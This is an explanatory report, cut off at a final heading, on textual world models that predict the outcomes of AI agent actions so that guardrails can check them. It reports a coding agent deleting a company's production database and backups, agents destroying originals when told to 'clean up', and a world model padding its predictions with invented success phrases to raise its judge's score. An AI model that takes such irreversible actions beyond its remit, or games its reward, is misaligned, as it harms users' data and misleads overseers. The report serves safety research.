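# Textual World Models for Testing an AI Agent's Actions Before They Are Taken

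## What is a textual dry run, and where did the idea come from?

A textual dry run is a test of an action that an AI agent has proposed but not yet carried out. A language model receives the situation and the proposed action and writes what it predicts would happen, in ordinary words or in the format of a screen or terminal. The agent, or whatever supervises it, uses that text to decide whether to go ahead. The technique comes from work on learned "world models" in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. Researchers have used language models as world models since 2023. The technique is of practical interest because agents work on live websites, servers and accounts, where some mistakes are permanent.

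### A nearly full disk

Suppose an administrator tells an agent to free space on a company server. The agent lists the largest directories, finds 38 gigabytes of database backups more than ninety days old on a 100-gigabyte disk, and proposes a command to delete them. Before the command runs, a second model receives the session so far and is asked what the command would do. It writes that disk usage would fall from 97 to 59 percent and the database would keep running, but the backups would be deleted without going to a trash folder, leaving the server with no copy of anything older than ninety days. Because of that last consequence, the administrator tells the agent to look at the log files instead.

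The agent is a language model that acts in steps and reads the result of each step before taking the next. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the server, and the action is the delete command. The state is everything true of the environment at a given moment, including every file and scheduled job. The agent receives only an observation, which is the part of the state that the terminal prints. Hidden state is the part that does not appear in any observation. For example, the nightly job that copies backups to another site may have been failing since spring without the agent having seen any sign of it.

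An irreversible action is one whose effects can't be undone, or can be undone only with great difficulty or expense. Deleting the last copy of a file is a clear example, but ordinary websites have many others. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points to Amazon, where submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings all have real effects. The standard example in *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket.

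Agents do make the backup mistake. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) categorized harmless-sounding wordings that had led computer-use agents to cause damage. It attributed 31 of them, or 35.6 percent, to phrases such as "clean up", "only the final version" and "optimize storage", which agents carried out by deleting originals or overwriting sources. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups, in one call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Notebookcheck explained that Railway stored the backups where the same command could delete them, and that the deletion required no confirmation. A dry run would have helped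 only if the model's prediction had accounted for how Railway stores backups.

### A function from situation and action to outcome

Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action the agent takes there. The environment turns the pair into a new state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, where $T$ is the transition function. If chance plays a part, $T$ gives a probability for each possible next state. A world model is a learned stand-in for $T$, a function $M$ that takes a state and an action and returns a prediction:

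$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks an estimate. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also requires the model's probability for each transition to be within a fixed error of the true probability. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a textual world model by its output alone. Such a model predicts the next state as text, which can be a description, a structured record or code, but its input can be a screenshot.

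This definition relies on $s_t$, which the agent never has. The agent has only an observation, $o_t = \Omega(s_t)$, where $\Omega$ selects what the environment displays. Suppose two servers show the same terminal screen, but the off-site copies are in order on one and stopped months ago on the other. Deleting the old backups is harmless on the first server and ruinous on the second, yet a model that uses only the current screen and the command must give the same prediction for both. The agent's history can distinguish the two servers if it includes, for example, a log showing a failed copy that the agent opened twenty steps earlier. If no such line ever appeared, the history doesn't help either.

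Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, accordingly split the job in two. A system first infers an internal estimate of the state from all past observations and actions, then predicts forward from that estimate. A language model can do both in one pass over the transcript, and the formula in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) has this shape:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

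Here $c$ is a standing prompt that includes the machine's starting condition, $o_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ are all observations and actions up to and including step $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters.

The left-hand side is an observation, but a safety checker needs to know how an action would change the state, which the screen may never show. For example, a successful delete command on a Linux terminal usually prints nothing, so a perfect prediction of the next screen would be an empty prompt.

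A capable agent may already carry much of this knowledge. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode a world model, which an outside procedure can recover from its choices alone. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition, $n$ the number of subgoals the agent can chain together and $\delta$ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the recovered estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

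$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The guarantee tightens as agents improve for common outcomes, but it is weak for rare ones. With $P = 0.01$, $n = 11$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the permitted error is about 0.047, nearly five times the probability itself, so a competent agent can still have no information about a rare accident. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and that every state can be reached from every other. The second assumption rules out permanently irreversible actions, so the theorem does not cover the cases for which people want dry runs.

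### What changes when the prediction is text

World models for games and robots mostly predict images, or vectors of numbers that only another network can use. Text, by contrast, can be read, edited, verified and fed back to an agent, as Li and colleagues note. It can also be checked against a written rule. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) contains 28 rule templates for judging what coding agents do. One template covers any action that "permanently deletes or clears" files, folders, database entries or other stored data instead of moving them to a trash folder from which they could be restored. A version of this rule applies even if an earlier backup exists. Another exempts text that only contains a delete command, such as a line written into a notes file. A person or another language model can see from the wording that the rule covers a prediction that the backups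 "disappear without passing through a trash folder".

The same openness makes textual predictions hard to grade. "Frees 38 gigabytes by removing old backups" and "the archive directory is now empty; usage stands at 59 percent" describe the same event in almost entirely different words. Li and colleagues observe that a textual state rarely has only one correct successor. It is more dangerous to make the opposite error and accept a prediction that closely resembles the truth but lacks the one detail the decision depends on. Their example is a predicted page in WebShop, a simulated online shop, that matches the real page except that the product the agent was looking for is missing. In the disk example, "removes old backups" is worded almost the same as "removes the only backups", but the second describes a much more serious loss.

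Many systems describe only what the action would change instead of predicting the whole next screen. This state-change description is quicker to read, but a reader cannot tell whether something it leaves out would stay the same or was overlooked.

### From practice to foresight

Chu and colleagues trace the ambition to build internal models of reality to philosophical accounts of mental models, beginning with Kenneth Craik in 1943. An early landmark in machine learning is Dyna, a family of programs by Richard Sutton. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton had such a program learn a navigation task by alternating between the world and a model of it that the program was learning at the same time. The 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, already allowed for models that are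 "ofttimes incorrect". It also specified that no planning comes between perception and action, so Dyna used its model for extra practice and did not consult it when choosing an action. In a dry run, the model is consulted at that point, before the agent acts.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a small controller to play the game Doom inside a learned model of the game. They first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a level where monsters throw fireballs. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. The controller trained only on the second network's output, which they called a dream. In the real game, the best controller survived 1,092 time steps on average, well above the 750 that count as solving the task. Other controllers had learned tricks that worked only in the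 dream.

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used one language model, without further training, both to propose actions and to describe the state each action would produce. They ran a tree search over these descriptions. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, the model predicted which facts an action would change, and a program updated the list of facts. With LLaMA-33B, the method solved 64 percent of problems two to six moves long, while ordinary step-by-step prompting solved almost none. Blocksworld is an easy test because every fact is visible and any move can be reversed.

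In 2024, researchers applied the idea to websites because actions there are harder to undo. Earlier web agents that searched for a plan did so by clicking through the actual site. To back out of a bad path, the program reset the site and replayed the earlier clicks, which is possible on a test copy but not on a live shop. Gu and colleagues replaced the exploratory clicks with predictions, first by prompting GPT-4o and then with a smaller model trained on more than 3.1 million recorded interactions. A month earlier, Chae and colleagues had trained their own model for the same purpose. In both cases, the model wrote a short description of what each candidate action would change.

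These models covered only the web. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, from June 2026, covers seven environments with a single model: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop operating systems. The Qwen Team used more than 10 million recorded interaction sequences to train it. One of their sample prompts, similar to the disk example, specifies a machine with only 2 gigabytes free and an installation that downloads completely but then fails to unpack for lack of space, leaving the downloaded file in the cache. The team mainly wanted to train agents, as Sutton had, but they also list irreversible operations among the situations where real execution is not feasible.

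### Three uses of one model

The same world model can therefore serve different purposes. In training, an agent practises on the model's predictions instead of in the real environment. The agent learns something false from the model's errors, but developers can still test the finished agent on real software before anyone relies on it. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model at that testing stage, generating whole episodes from candidate starting conditions and predicting whether a trained agent would fail in them.

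The other two uses, choosing actions and checking them, happen when the agent is about to act. This report focuses on these two uses and calls both "dry runs". A dry run can predict one step ahead or use a rollout, a chain of predictions in which each starts from the one before. The number of steps is called the horizon. A dry run does not use a sandbox, which is a real but isolated copy of the environment where the command actually runs.

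In choosing, the agent proposes several candidate actions, the model predicts the outcome of each, and a scoring step picks the one that best serves the task. The agent takes the action $a$ with the highest $\text{score}(M(h_t, a))$, where $h_t$ is the history so far. In checking, the agent has already settled on an action, and a guardrail, a component that can block the action or send it back, tests only whether $M(h_t, a)$ is acceptable. Li and colleagues divide the two slightly differently, counting the ranking of finished candidates as a form of checking.

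An action can advance the task and still be harmful. If the task is to free space on a server, deleting every backup may score highest because it frees the most. A scoring step that measures only task progress will select that action, and a guardrail with a rule about permanent deletion will block it if the prediction includes the deletion. If the prediction omits the deletion, the harmful action gets through (a miss). If the prediction wrongly includes a loss, the agent abandons a harmless step (a false alarm).

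## How is a textual world model built, and what does it leave out?

Whether a prediction mentions a deletion depends on the model's information about the environment, the form of its output and what was rewarded in training. To supply that information, developers can prompt an existing language model and rely on its earlier training, train a model on recordings of past actions, give a model documents about the software, or have a model write a program that serves as the simulator.

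### Prompting and training

Prompting needs no data. The developer shows a general-purpose language model the current page and a proposed action and asks what would happen, as Gu and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But Li and colleagues point out that such a prompt adds no knowledge. If the model's original training did not cover an environment, such as a company's in-house billing tool, the prediction is only a plausible guess.

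Training needs recordings of the environment at work. Each recording breaks down into triples of a state, an action and the state that followed. The developer adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded outcomes more probable, which means minimizing

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

In practice the recordings usually contain observations in place of full states, so hidden state never enters the training data.

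*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training a world model. Web agents practised with one of two versions of the language model GPT-oss-120b as their world model, one trained on recorded browsing and the other only prompted. Agents that practised with the trained version completed 31.0 percent of tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, compared with 20.9 percent for the others. On live websites the figures were 35.4 and 28.6 percent. The comparison is indirect because it measures the agents' success rather than the accuracy of the world model's predictions, but the rest of the set-up was the same for both.

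Models need more data when the environment is more open. In figures that Li and colleagues collected, models of text games about household chores and simple science stopped improving at around 20,000 trajectories (recorded sequences of steps). Models of the simulated shop WebShop were still improving at 70,000, and models of a large set of software tools were still improving at 160,000.

Recordings of irreversible actions are the data a safety dry run most needs, but they are likely to be rare even in large datasets, because each one exists only if someone carried out the action and kept the log. Developers can have a language model invent the missing transitions. Li and colleagues describe one system, Simia, that produced more than 90,000 artificial transitions from a handful of examples. Invented data is easy to produce, but it has the same gaps as the model that invented it.

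### Adding documents

Another way to supply missing knowledge is to look it up when the agent needs it. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with software tutorials. The system turns the task into a search query, fetches the tutorial passages closest to it in meaning, and has a language model re-rank them by relevance. The re-ranking matters because a search for "fork chatgpt" can return general guides to forking a Git repository. The world model then uses the best passages and the current screen to write out the likely next steps for each candidate action.

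In one example from Mei and colleagues, the agent has to insert a screenshot file at the cursor in a document. It lost the cursor position and got stuck without a tutorial, but when given one, it used the Insert Image command and kept its place. Mei and colleagues also had three language models write complete plans, and one of the three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether each plan matched a reference procedure. Between 50 and 65 percent of plans matched without tutorials, compared with 85 to 95 percent with them. The reference procedures also came from tutorials, so part of the gain may be the model repeating the right tutorial page.

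The method works only if up-to-date documents exist. Tutorials also tend to cover how to do a task and may include little about what is lost in doing it.

It is also unclear how much the predictions add once the agent has the documents. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave tutorials both to the model that proposed actions and to the model that chose among them, then tested the agent on 360 desktop tasks with and without predicted outcomes. With Qwen3.8-27B and up to 50 steps per task, the agent succeeded on 71.0 percent of tasks without predictions and on 70.2 to 71.7 percent with R-WoM's predictions. Even with real screenshots of each action's result, which the team obtained by running the action in a virtual machine and then resetting it, the agent succeeded on only 70.1 to 72.3 percent. The team measured task completion,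 so it is still unclear whether predictions would help a guardrail notice damage.

### Writing the simulator as a program

A language model can also write a program that computes outcomes, instead of predicting each one itself. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early version. The program is a Python class with a function `step(s, a)` that returns the next state, a reward and a flag for whether the episode has ended. It counts as correct if it reproduces every recorded transition.

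In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a program that simulates a game, given the game's written rules and a few recorded matches. Their system turned each recorded move into a set of automatic tests and sent the error messages from failed tests back to the language model until the program passed them all or the budget ran out. A search algorithm that planned with these programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games. Such programs can be very cheap to produce. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that model calls for its experiments, which included tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, cost about $2 in total.

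A program gives the same answer every time, and a person can read and repair it. But it works only in environments whose rules can be written as code, and each new environment needs a new program. Hidden state is also a problem. For card games, Lehrach and colleagues normally use tests that require recordings showing every player's hand. When an agent sees only its own cards, the researchers can check only that the program finds some hidden course of play that leads to what the agent saw. More than one course of play can pass this check.

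*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to text environments where the recordings contain only what the agent saw. Its programs keep a running estimate of the hidden state, predict from it, and correct it when the real observation arrives. In a simulated kitchen, for example, the agent may learn that a drawer is closed but not what is in it, so the program has to estimate the contents. A language model repairs the program from a list of its 16 most serious errors, and the system keeps a repair only if it improves predictions on a separate set of recordings. Varied wording is also a problem, because the same fact can be phrased in many ways and a small change can break an exact match.

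The typical error in turning a description into code is an omission. In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 16 language models turn plain descriptions of 101 planning domains into formal rules. For each action, the rules had to list the preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and the effects (what the action changes). The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60 percent on both without error correction, and most of the mistakes the team examined were missing preconditions or effects. These results are from early 2025 and newer models are much stronger, but the type of error matters for dry runs because a program with a missing effect still runs without an error message, and its output shows that nothing happened.

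### Qwen-AgentWorld in detail

*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows how a developer trains one model for many environments. The seven environments differ in what the agent does and what it gets back:

| Environment | The agent's action | The observation to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A structured request | The tool's reply |
| Web search | A query or a page to extract | Results or page text |
| Software engineering | Reading, editing or running files | File contents, changes and program output |
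| Terminal | Commands and keystrokes | Printed output |
| Android | Taps, swipes and typing | An outline of the screen's elements |
| Websites | Clicks, typing and navigation | An accessibility tree |
| Desktop systems | Mouse and keyboard input | An accessibility tree |

An accessibility tree is the nested list of headings, buttons and fields that screen readers use. It lets the model treat a graphical interface as text.

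To get the recordings, the Qwen Team ran agents on its own servers and virtual machines, collected public material such as terminal recordings and tool-call logs, and reused trajectories from developing its other models. The team then removed steps on graphical interfaces where the screen looked the same before and after the action. Most of these steps came from slow systems, and they would have taught the model to copy the previous screen. But this filter also removes clicks that change something on a server without changing the page, so it may discard examples of the invisible consequences that a safety check needs.

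The model's prompt has up to five parts: a description of its job, the available actions, the starting condition of the environment, worked examples, and a simulation instruction. In the sample prompt with the failed installation, the starting condition lists 41 gigabytes of free disk space, but the simulation instruction specifies only 2. The team trains the model to follow such instructions so that developers can stage rare failures. In a dry run, an operator could use the starting condition to supply facts not shown on the screen, such as where a cloud provider stores its backups. The simulation instruction should not specify a result, because the model is supposed to predict it.

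Training has three stages. In the first, continued pre-training, the model learns to predict the environment's replies in the recordings. The training data also includes texts on law, medicine, finance, industrial control and other fields, since simulating a hospital's information system requires medical knowledge. Many recorded replies only repeat the request, so the team measures how much of each reply is new. It trains the model on only 5 percent of the text in the most repetitive replies, but on the full contents of a newly opened file.

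The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to reason in writing before it predicts. A general reasoning model made three attempts at each of 10,250 examples, a judge picked the best attempt for each, and 7,094 of those passed the quality threshold. The third stage, reinforcement learning on 92,308 examples, uses only one step from each trajectory because training collapsed when many examples shared the same long history.

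The reward in this last stage comes mainly from a judge, which is another language model. It compares the prediction with the real reply and gives 1 to 5 points each for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, for a total between 5 and 25. For some examples, a small program also checks the prediction and gives it 25 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The team then combines the two scores, weighting the judge's to the program's at nine to one.

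They tried two simpler rewards. In one, the judge decided whether the new prediction was closer to the real reply than one the model made before this stage of training. The model learned slowly, because each yes-or-no answer carried little information. In the other, the judge decided whether the prediction could have come from a real environment. The model hardly learned at all, because when a prediction is almost identical to the real reply, the judge's answer is close to arbitrary.

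Even with the reward the team kept, the model began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. Such phrases would be dangerous in a dry run, where a guardrail could treat the invented text as a predicted success. In response, the team had the judge require an exact match wherever only one answer is possible, and relied on the checking programs as a fixed reference.

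### Full pages and change descriptions

No prediction contains the whole state, because every format is an abstraction that keeps some distinctions and drops the rest. Let $\phi(s)$ be the description of a state $s$. If two different outcomes $s$ and $s'$ have the same description, so that $\phi(s) = \phi(s')$, a reader can't tell from it which one is predicted. This is harmless if both outcomes call for the same decision, but dangerous if the agent should go ahead in one case and stop in the other.

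A model that predicts the full next state writes out everything the agent would see. Li and colleagues consider this the better choice for short observations, such as those in text games and code execution. A web page can run to thousands of words, and a click typically changes only a few of them, so a model can score well by copying the old page. Developers of web agents therefore often ask the model to describe only what changes.

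Ding and colleagues use both formats in sequence. Their model first describes the change $\Delta$ and then applies it to the current page:

$$\hat{\Delta} = M(o_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = \text{apply}(o_t, \hat{\Delta})$$

GPT-oss-120b created the training data by comparing recorded pages from before and after each action and describing the difference. The world model learned to write the same description from the earlier page and the action alone. It was not trained for the second step, in which it follows an instruction to edit the page. For changes within a page, 97 percent of its descriptions matched the reference. About 36 percent of actions opened a substantially different page. These pages are harder to predict, and a GPT-5 judge rated about 12 percent of the predictions for them completely wrong.

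*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of Word, Excel and PowerPoint in which one network describes in text how an action changes the screen, and a second redraws the screenshot to match. For example, when the action is a click on column H of a spreadsheet, the first network describes the column as selected and highlighted and the rest of the interface as unchanged, and the second draws the highlight. The image gives the agent the kind of input it normally works with. Most agents did worse when given the text and the image together, possibly because the two sometimes contradicted each other.

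An invented example shows what each format keeps. A customer has asked an agent to cut the cost of a photo storage account. The account page lists the current plan (200 gigabytes), the space in use (140 gigabytes), the price, a menu and several advertisements. The agent proposes to click "Switch to Basic", which would reduce the storage to 50 gigabytes. The real next page would show the new plan, its price and a notice that 90 gigabytes of photos will be deleted in seven days. It would not show that a relative's phone also backs up to this account and will no longer be able to do so.

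| Format | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Full next page as text | All visible text, including the deletion notice, among many unchanged lines | Colors and layout; the relative's backups |
| State-change description | The new plan and price, and the notice if the model includes it | Everything unchanged; the relative's backups |
| Description applied to the old page | A complete page on which the agent can plan further steps | Any change missing from the description; the relative's backups |
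| Description drawn as a screenshot | The look of the page and the position of its buttons | Any change missing from the description, and possibly small print; the relative's backups |

Suppose the description mentions the new plan and the lower price but omits the notice about the photos. Someone reading only the description carefully might ask about them. But once the model applies the description to the old page, the result is a complete page with the Basic plan, the lower price and no notice, which looks like evidence that the photos are safe.

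The training data makes such omissions more likely. In both systems, a language model wrote the reference descriptions by comparing what was visible before and after each action. The descriptions therefore omit any consequence that was not on screen or that the annotating model missed or treated as unimportant. During reinforcement learning, Guan and colleagues also deduct points when a predicted description is much longer or shorter than the reference, to discourage invented changes. If the reference omits a side effect, a prediction that describes it can lose points for being too long.

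### From matching words to matching decisions

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for scoring predictions, and Li and colleagues order the existing rules by how far they go beyond comparing wording. The simplest rules count matching words or check whether the prediction is identical to the real text. A program can compute such a score reliably, and adding self-praise to a prediction does not raise it, but a correct paraphrase loses points.

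Other rules compare the meaning of the prediction with that of the real outcome. Some systems convert both texts into vectors and measure how close the vectors are, while Guan and colleagues and the Qwen Team use a language model as the judge. Both methods allow for paraphrases, but they still measure overall similarity.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, showed why overall similarity is not enough. They worked with WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, and altered real pages in two ways. One alteration removed products that the agent did not need, so its next action stayed the same. The other removed the product it was looking for, so the next action became impossible. A useful score should rate the first page higher. Most of the scores did the opposite:

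| Score | Irrelevant products removed | Target product removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Agent picks the same action | 0.600 | 0.370 |
| Huang and colleagues' score | 0.763 | 0.100 |

Huang and colleagues call this metric inversion. The page without the target closely matches the real one in wording and meaning because only one item is missing, but the agent's decision depends on that item. Exact matching didn't help, since it gave both pages zero. The last row is the least surprising result in the table, because the team designed their score to detect changes in the agent's next action. The language model judge provides stronger evidence, since it ranked the pages in the wrong order by a wide margin.

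Their alternative, the Behavior Consistency Reward, measures what the prediction does to a decision. It uses a second language model, the reference agent, whose parameters stay fixed. Let $a^*$ be the action that came next in the recording, $|a^*|$ its length in tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), and $h$ the history. The reference agent's average log-probability for that action, given a page $s$, is

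$$\bar{\ell}(s) = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a^* \mid h, s)$$

and the reward for a predicted page $\hat{s}$ is

$$R = -\left|\bar{\ell}(\hat{s}) - \bar{\ell}(s)\right|$$

Suppose the recorded action is a click on the right product. If the reference agent gives it an average probability of 0.8 per token on the real page but 0.1 on the predicted page, the reward is $-\ln 8$, or about $-2.08$. The best possible reward is zero. Predictions that make the right action more obvious than it is on the real page also receive a lower reward, which discourages the model from simulating an environment easier than the real one.

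Huang and colleagues trained a world model with this reward. They then took the tasks that an agent could solve on the real site and measured the share it still solved when they replayed the actions it had chosen inside the world model on that site. For a small agent, Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 34.5 to 48.3 percent, while a word-overlap reward lowered it to 31.0 percent. The agent could solve only 29 of the 200 tasks on the real site, so the improvement amounts to four tasks. The share of predictions that matched the real page exactly barely changed, from 79.05 to 79.19 percent. With GPT-5 as the agent, the share of tasks still solved rose by one percentage point. Still, the new reward improved the result in 13 of 16 combinations of agent, environment and base model, and tied in the other three.

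Bai and colleagues found a similar conflict without using reinforcement learning. When they added a memory for exact wording to their programs, the predicted text came closer to the real text, but the programs became less useful for choosing actions. Results like these explain why researchers have begun to reward predictions for their effect on decisions. The shift is far from complete. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which came out two months after Huang and colleagues' paper, still relies mainly on a judge that scores similarity.

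A reward based on the agent's next action is also better suited to training a world model for choosing actions than for checking them. In the disk example, an agent that has just deleted the old backups would probably look at the free space next, whether or not the prediction mentioned that those backups were the only copies. Leaving out that fact would therefore barely lower the world model's reward. A reward for checking would have to compare a guardrail's decision on the predicted outcome with its decision on the real one, which requires recordings in which the damage is visible.

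## How does an agent use the model to choose an action, and does it choose better?

In most experiments, choosing actions by their predicted results raises the share of tasks an agent completes by a few percentage points. But part of the gain comes just from comparing several candidate actions, and some of the stronger agents gain nothing from the predictions.

### The loop, step by step

The best-known agent that chooses actions in this way is WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues built around GPT-4o. It repeats six steps:

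1. A language model proposes several possible actions for the current page.
2. It drops the proposals that are clearly irrelevant.
3. The world model describes what each remaining action would change.
4. GPT-4o scores how far each predicted result advances the task.
5. The agent carries out the action with the highest score.
6. The agent reads the real page that follows, and the loop starts again.

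The loop ends when the agent issues a stop action, reaches the step limit or repeats an action more than three times. If $A'_t$ is the filtered set of candidates and $o_t$ the current page, the choice is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A'_t} \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a))$$

Control engineers call this pattern model predictive control. The simulation may run several steps ahead, but the agent carries out only the first action and then plans again from the real result. This lets it recover at the next step if a prediction was wrong, unless the action was irreversible.

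In one example from Gu and colleagues, the agent has to go to a shop's "Data Storage" category and buy the cheapest 512 GB disk. It considers three actions. To look two steps ahead, a language model also imagines the next click on each predicted page:

| Candidate action | Predicted result | Imagined next click | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Office Products" | Subcategories for office electronics, supplies and furniture | "Office Electronics" | Printers and similar products |
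| Click "Electronics" | Subcategories for computers, accessories and car electronics | "Computers & Accessories" | Subcategories that include "Data Storage" |
| Type "Disk" in the search box | A list of products with prices | "Electronics" | The electronics subcategories |

GPT-4o rates each simulated path 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. Side effects do not affect the rating. WebDreamer simulates several paths for each action, rates them more than once and averages the ratings. In the example, "Electronics" scores 0.8, which could come from, for instance, five ratings of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The other two actions score 0.4 and 0.1, so the agent clicks "Electronics". Gu and colleagues had the agent look only one step ahead in their main experiments, because success fell when it looked further ahead.

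Chae and colleagues' web agent, WMA, uses almost the same loop but scores actions differently. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to estimate how far through the task the agent would be after an action. In the training data, the action at step $t$ of an $n$-step recording had the value $t/n$.

The loop also works outside the browser. Li and colleagues describe a system for software engineering that writes an imaginary test report for each candidate patch and runs the real, slower tests only on the best one. FOREAGENT works on machine-learning projects in which a single training run takes hours. It predicts which of two programs will perform better and, if its confidence is high enough, runs only that one.

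### Ranking, blocking and sending back

WebDreamer and WMA rank the candidate actions, so the agent carries out the least bad one even if all of them are bad. A guardrail that accepts or blocks a single action avoids this, but it leaves the agent without a replacement. A system can also send rejected actions back to the agent with the reasons for rejecting them, so that the agent can propose something better.

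Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, built a system of this last kind, called WAC. The world model first predicts the result of each candidate. A judge model then answers a fixed set of questions about each prediction, and the system converts the answers into a confidence $c$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written reason $r$. If the best candidate reaches a threshold $\theta$, the agent carries it out. Otherwise the agent receives the list

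$$G_t = \{(a^{(i)}, r^{(i)}) : c^{(i)} < \theta\}$$

and proposes new actions, which compete with the best of the old ones. WAC also consults the world model before the agent proposes anything. If a routing step finds the situation difficult, the world model suggests in words what to do next, and the agent turns the suggestion into specific actions.

If WAC reaches its limit on rounds, the agent carries out the highest-rated action so far, even if its confidence is below the threshold. This makes sense on a benchmark, where an agent that does nothing fails the task, but a guardrail on a live account would have to stop or ask a person instead.

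The evidence that sending actions back works better than ranking is thin. Shen and colleagues tested WAC on VisualWebArena, a benchmark with test copies of a classified-ads site, a shop and a Reddit-style forum. With the model Qwen3-VL-Plus, WAC completed 24.5 percent of 233 tasks, compared with 22.7 percent for WebDreamer, a difference of four tasks. On the 56 classified-ads tasks, they added the parts one at a time:

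| System | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.4 |
| With prediction and ranking (WebDreamer) | 32.1 |
| With rejected actions sent back | 33.9 |
| With advice before proposing (full WAC) | 35.7 |

Each row is better than the one above it by a single task, and the models sampled their answers at random, so a second run could easily change the order.

When WAC started from one proposed action instead of several, it still completed 35.7 percent of these tasks. Feedback may therefore replace some of the sampling, which would reduce the number of calls to the world model. In an earlier experiment by Chae and colleagues, however, feedback helped much less than ranking several candidates. GPT-4o-mini alone succeeded on 11.6 percent of map tasks. Letting it revise its one action after reading the predicted result raised this to 13.4 percent, while ranking several candidates raised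 it to 22.3 percent.

### The first results, from 2024 and 2025

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that acted without simulation, and with one that searched by really clicking through the site and backtracking. They used VisualWebArena and two benchmarks on live websites, Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) and Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks). The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
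|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as world model | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, untrained 7B world model | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, same 7B model after training | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Search on the site itself | 26.2 | not possible | not possible |

Real search had the highest success rate where it was possible, but it was slow. A shopping task took 88 seconds on average without simulation or search, 179 seconds with WebDreamer and 786 seconds with real search. On the other two sites, WebDreamer nearly tripled the baseline time. Its success rate came within three percentage points of real search, and the agent didn't have to undo any actions.

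The agent's performance depended on the quality of the world model. On two of the three benchmarks, the agent did slightly worse with predictions from the untrained 7B model than with no predictions. Training brought that model close to GPT-4o, which is much larger.

A sceptic could attribute WebDreamer's gain to the comparison of several actions, with the predictions adding nothing. Gu and colleagues tested this on the shopping tasks by removing the simulation and having GPT-4o score the candidate actions directly:

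| Method | Shopping tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No selection | 21.1 |
| Scoring without simulation | 22.8 |
| Full WebDreamer | 29.8 |
| WebDreamer without the filtering step | 27.2 |

On these figures, most of the gain came from the predictions. But the full system completed only about eight more tasks than the version that scored actions without simulation. In the main comparison, the full system completed 26.3 percent of the shopping tasks, so results for the same set-up can differ by several points.

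Chae and colleagues found gains of a similar size on WebArena. WMA raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8 to 16.6 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.4 to 13.5 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, the gain was largest on maps (from 11.6 to 22.3 percent) and almost zero on the shopping site (from 18.8 to 19.3 percent). Chae and colleagues suggest that the shopping site was harder to learn because each search produces a different list of products.

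Another comparison, on 200 tasks, included a test without predictions. Scoring the actions alone gave 18.0 percent, and adding predictions from the trained world model gave 22.0 percent. Predictions from GPT-4o-mini, which had two examples in its prompt but no training, gave 17.5 percent, so they did not help, as with the untrained 7B model.

### Which predictions help a ranker?

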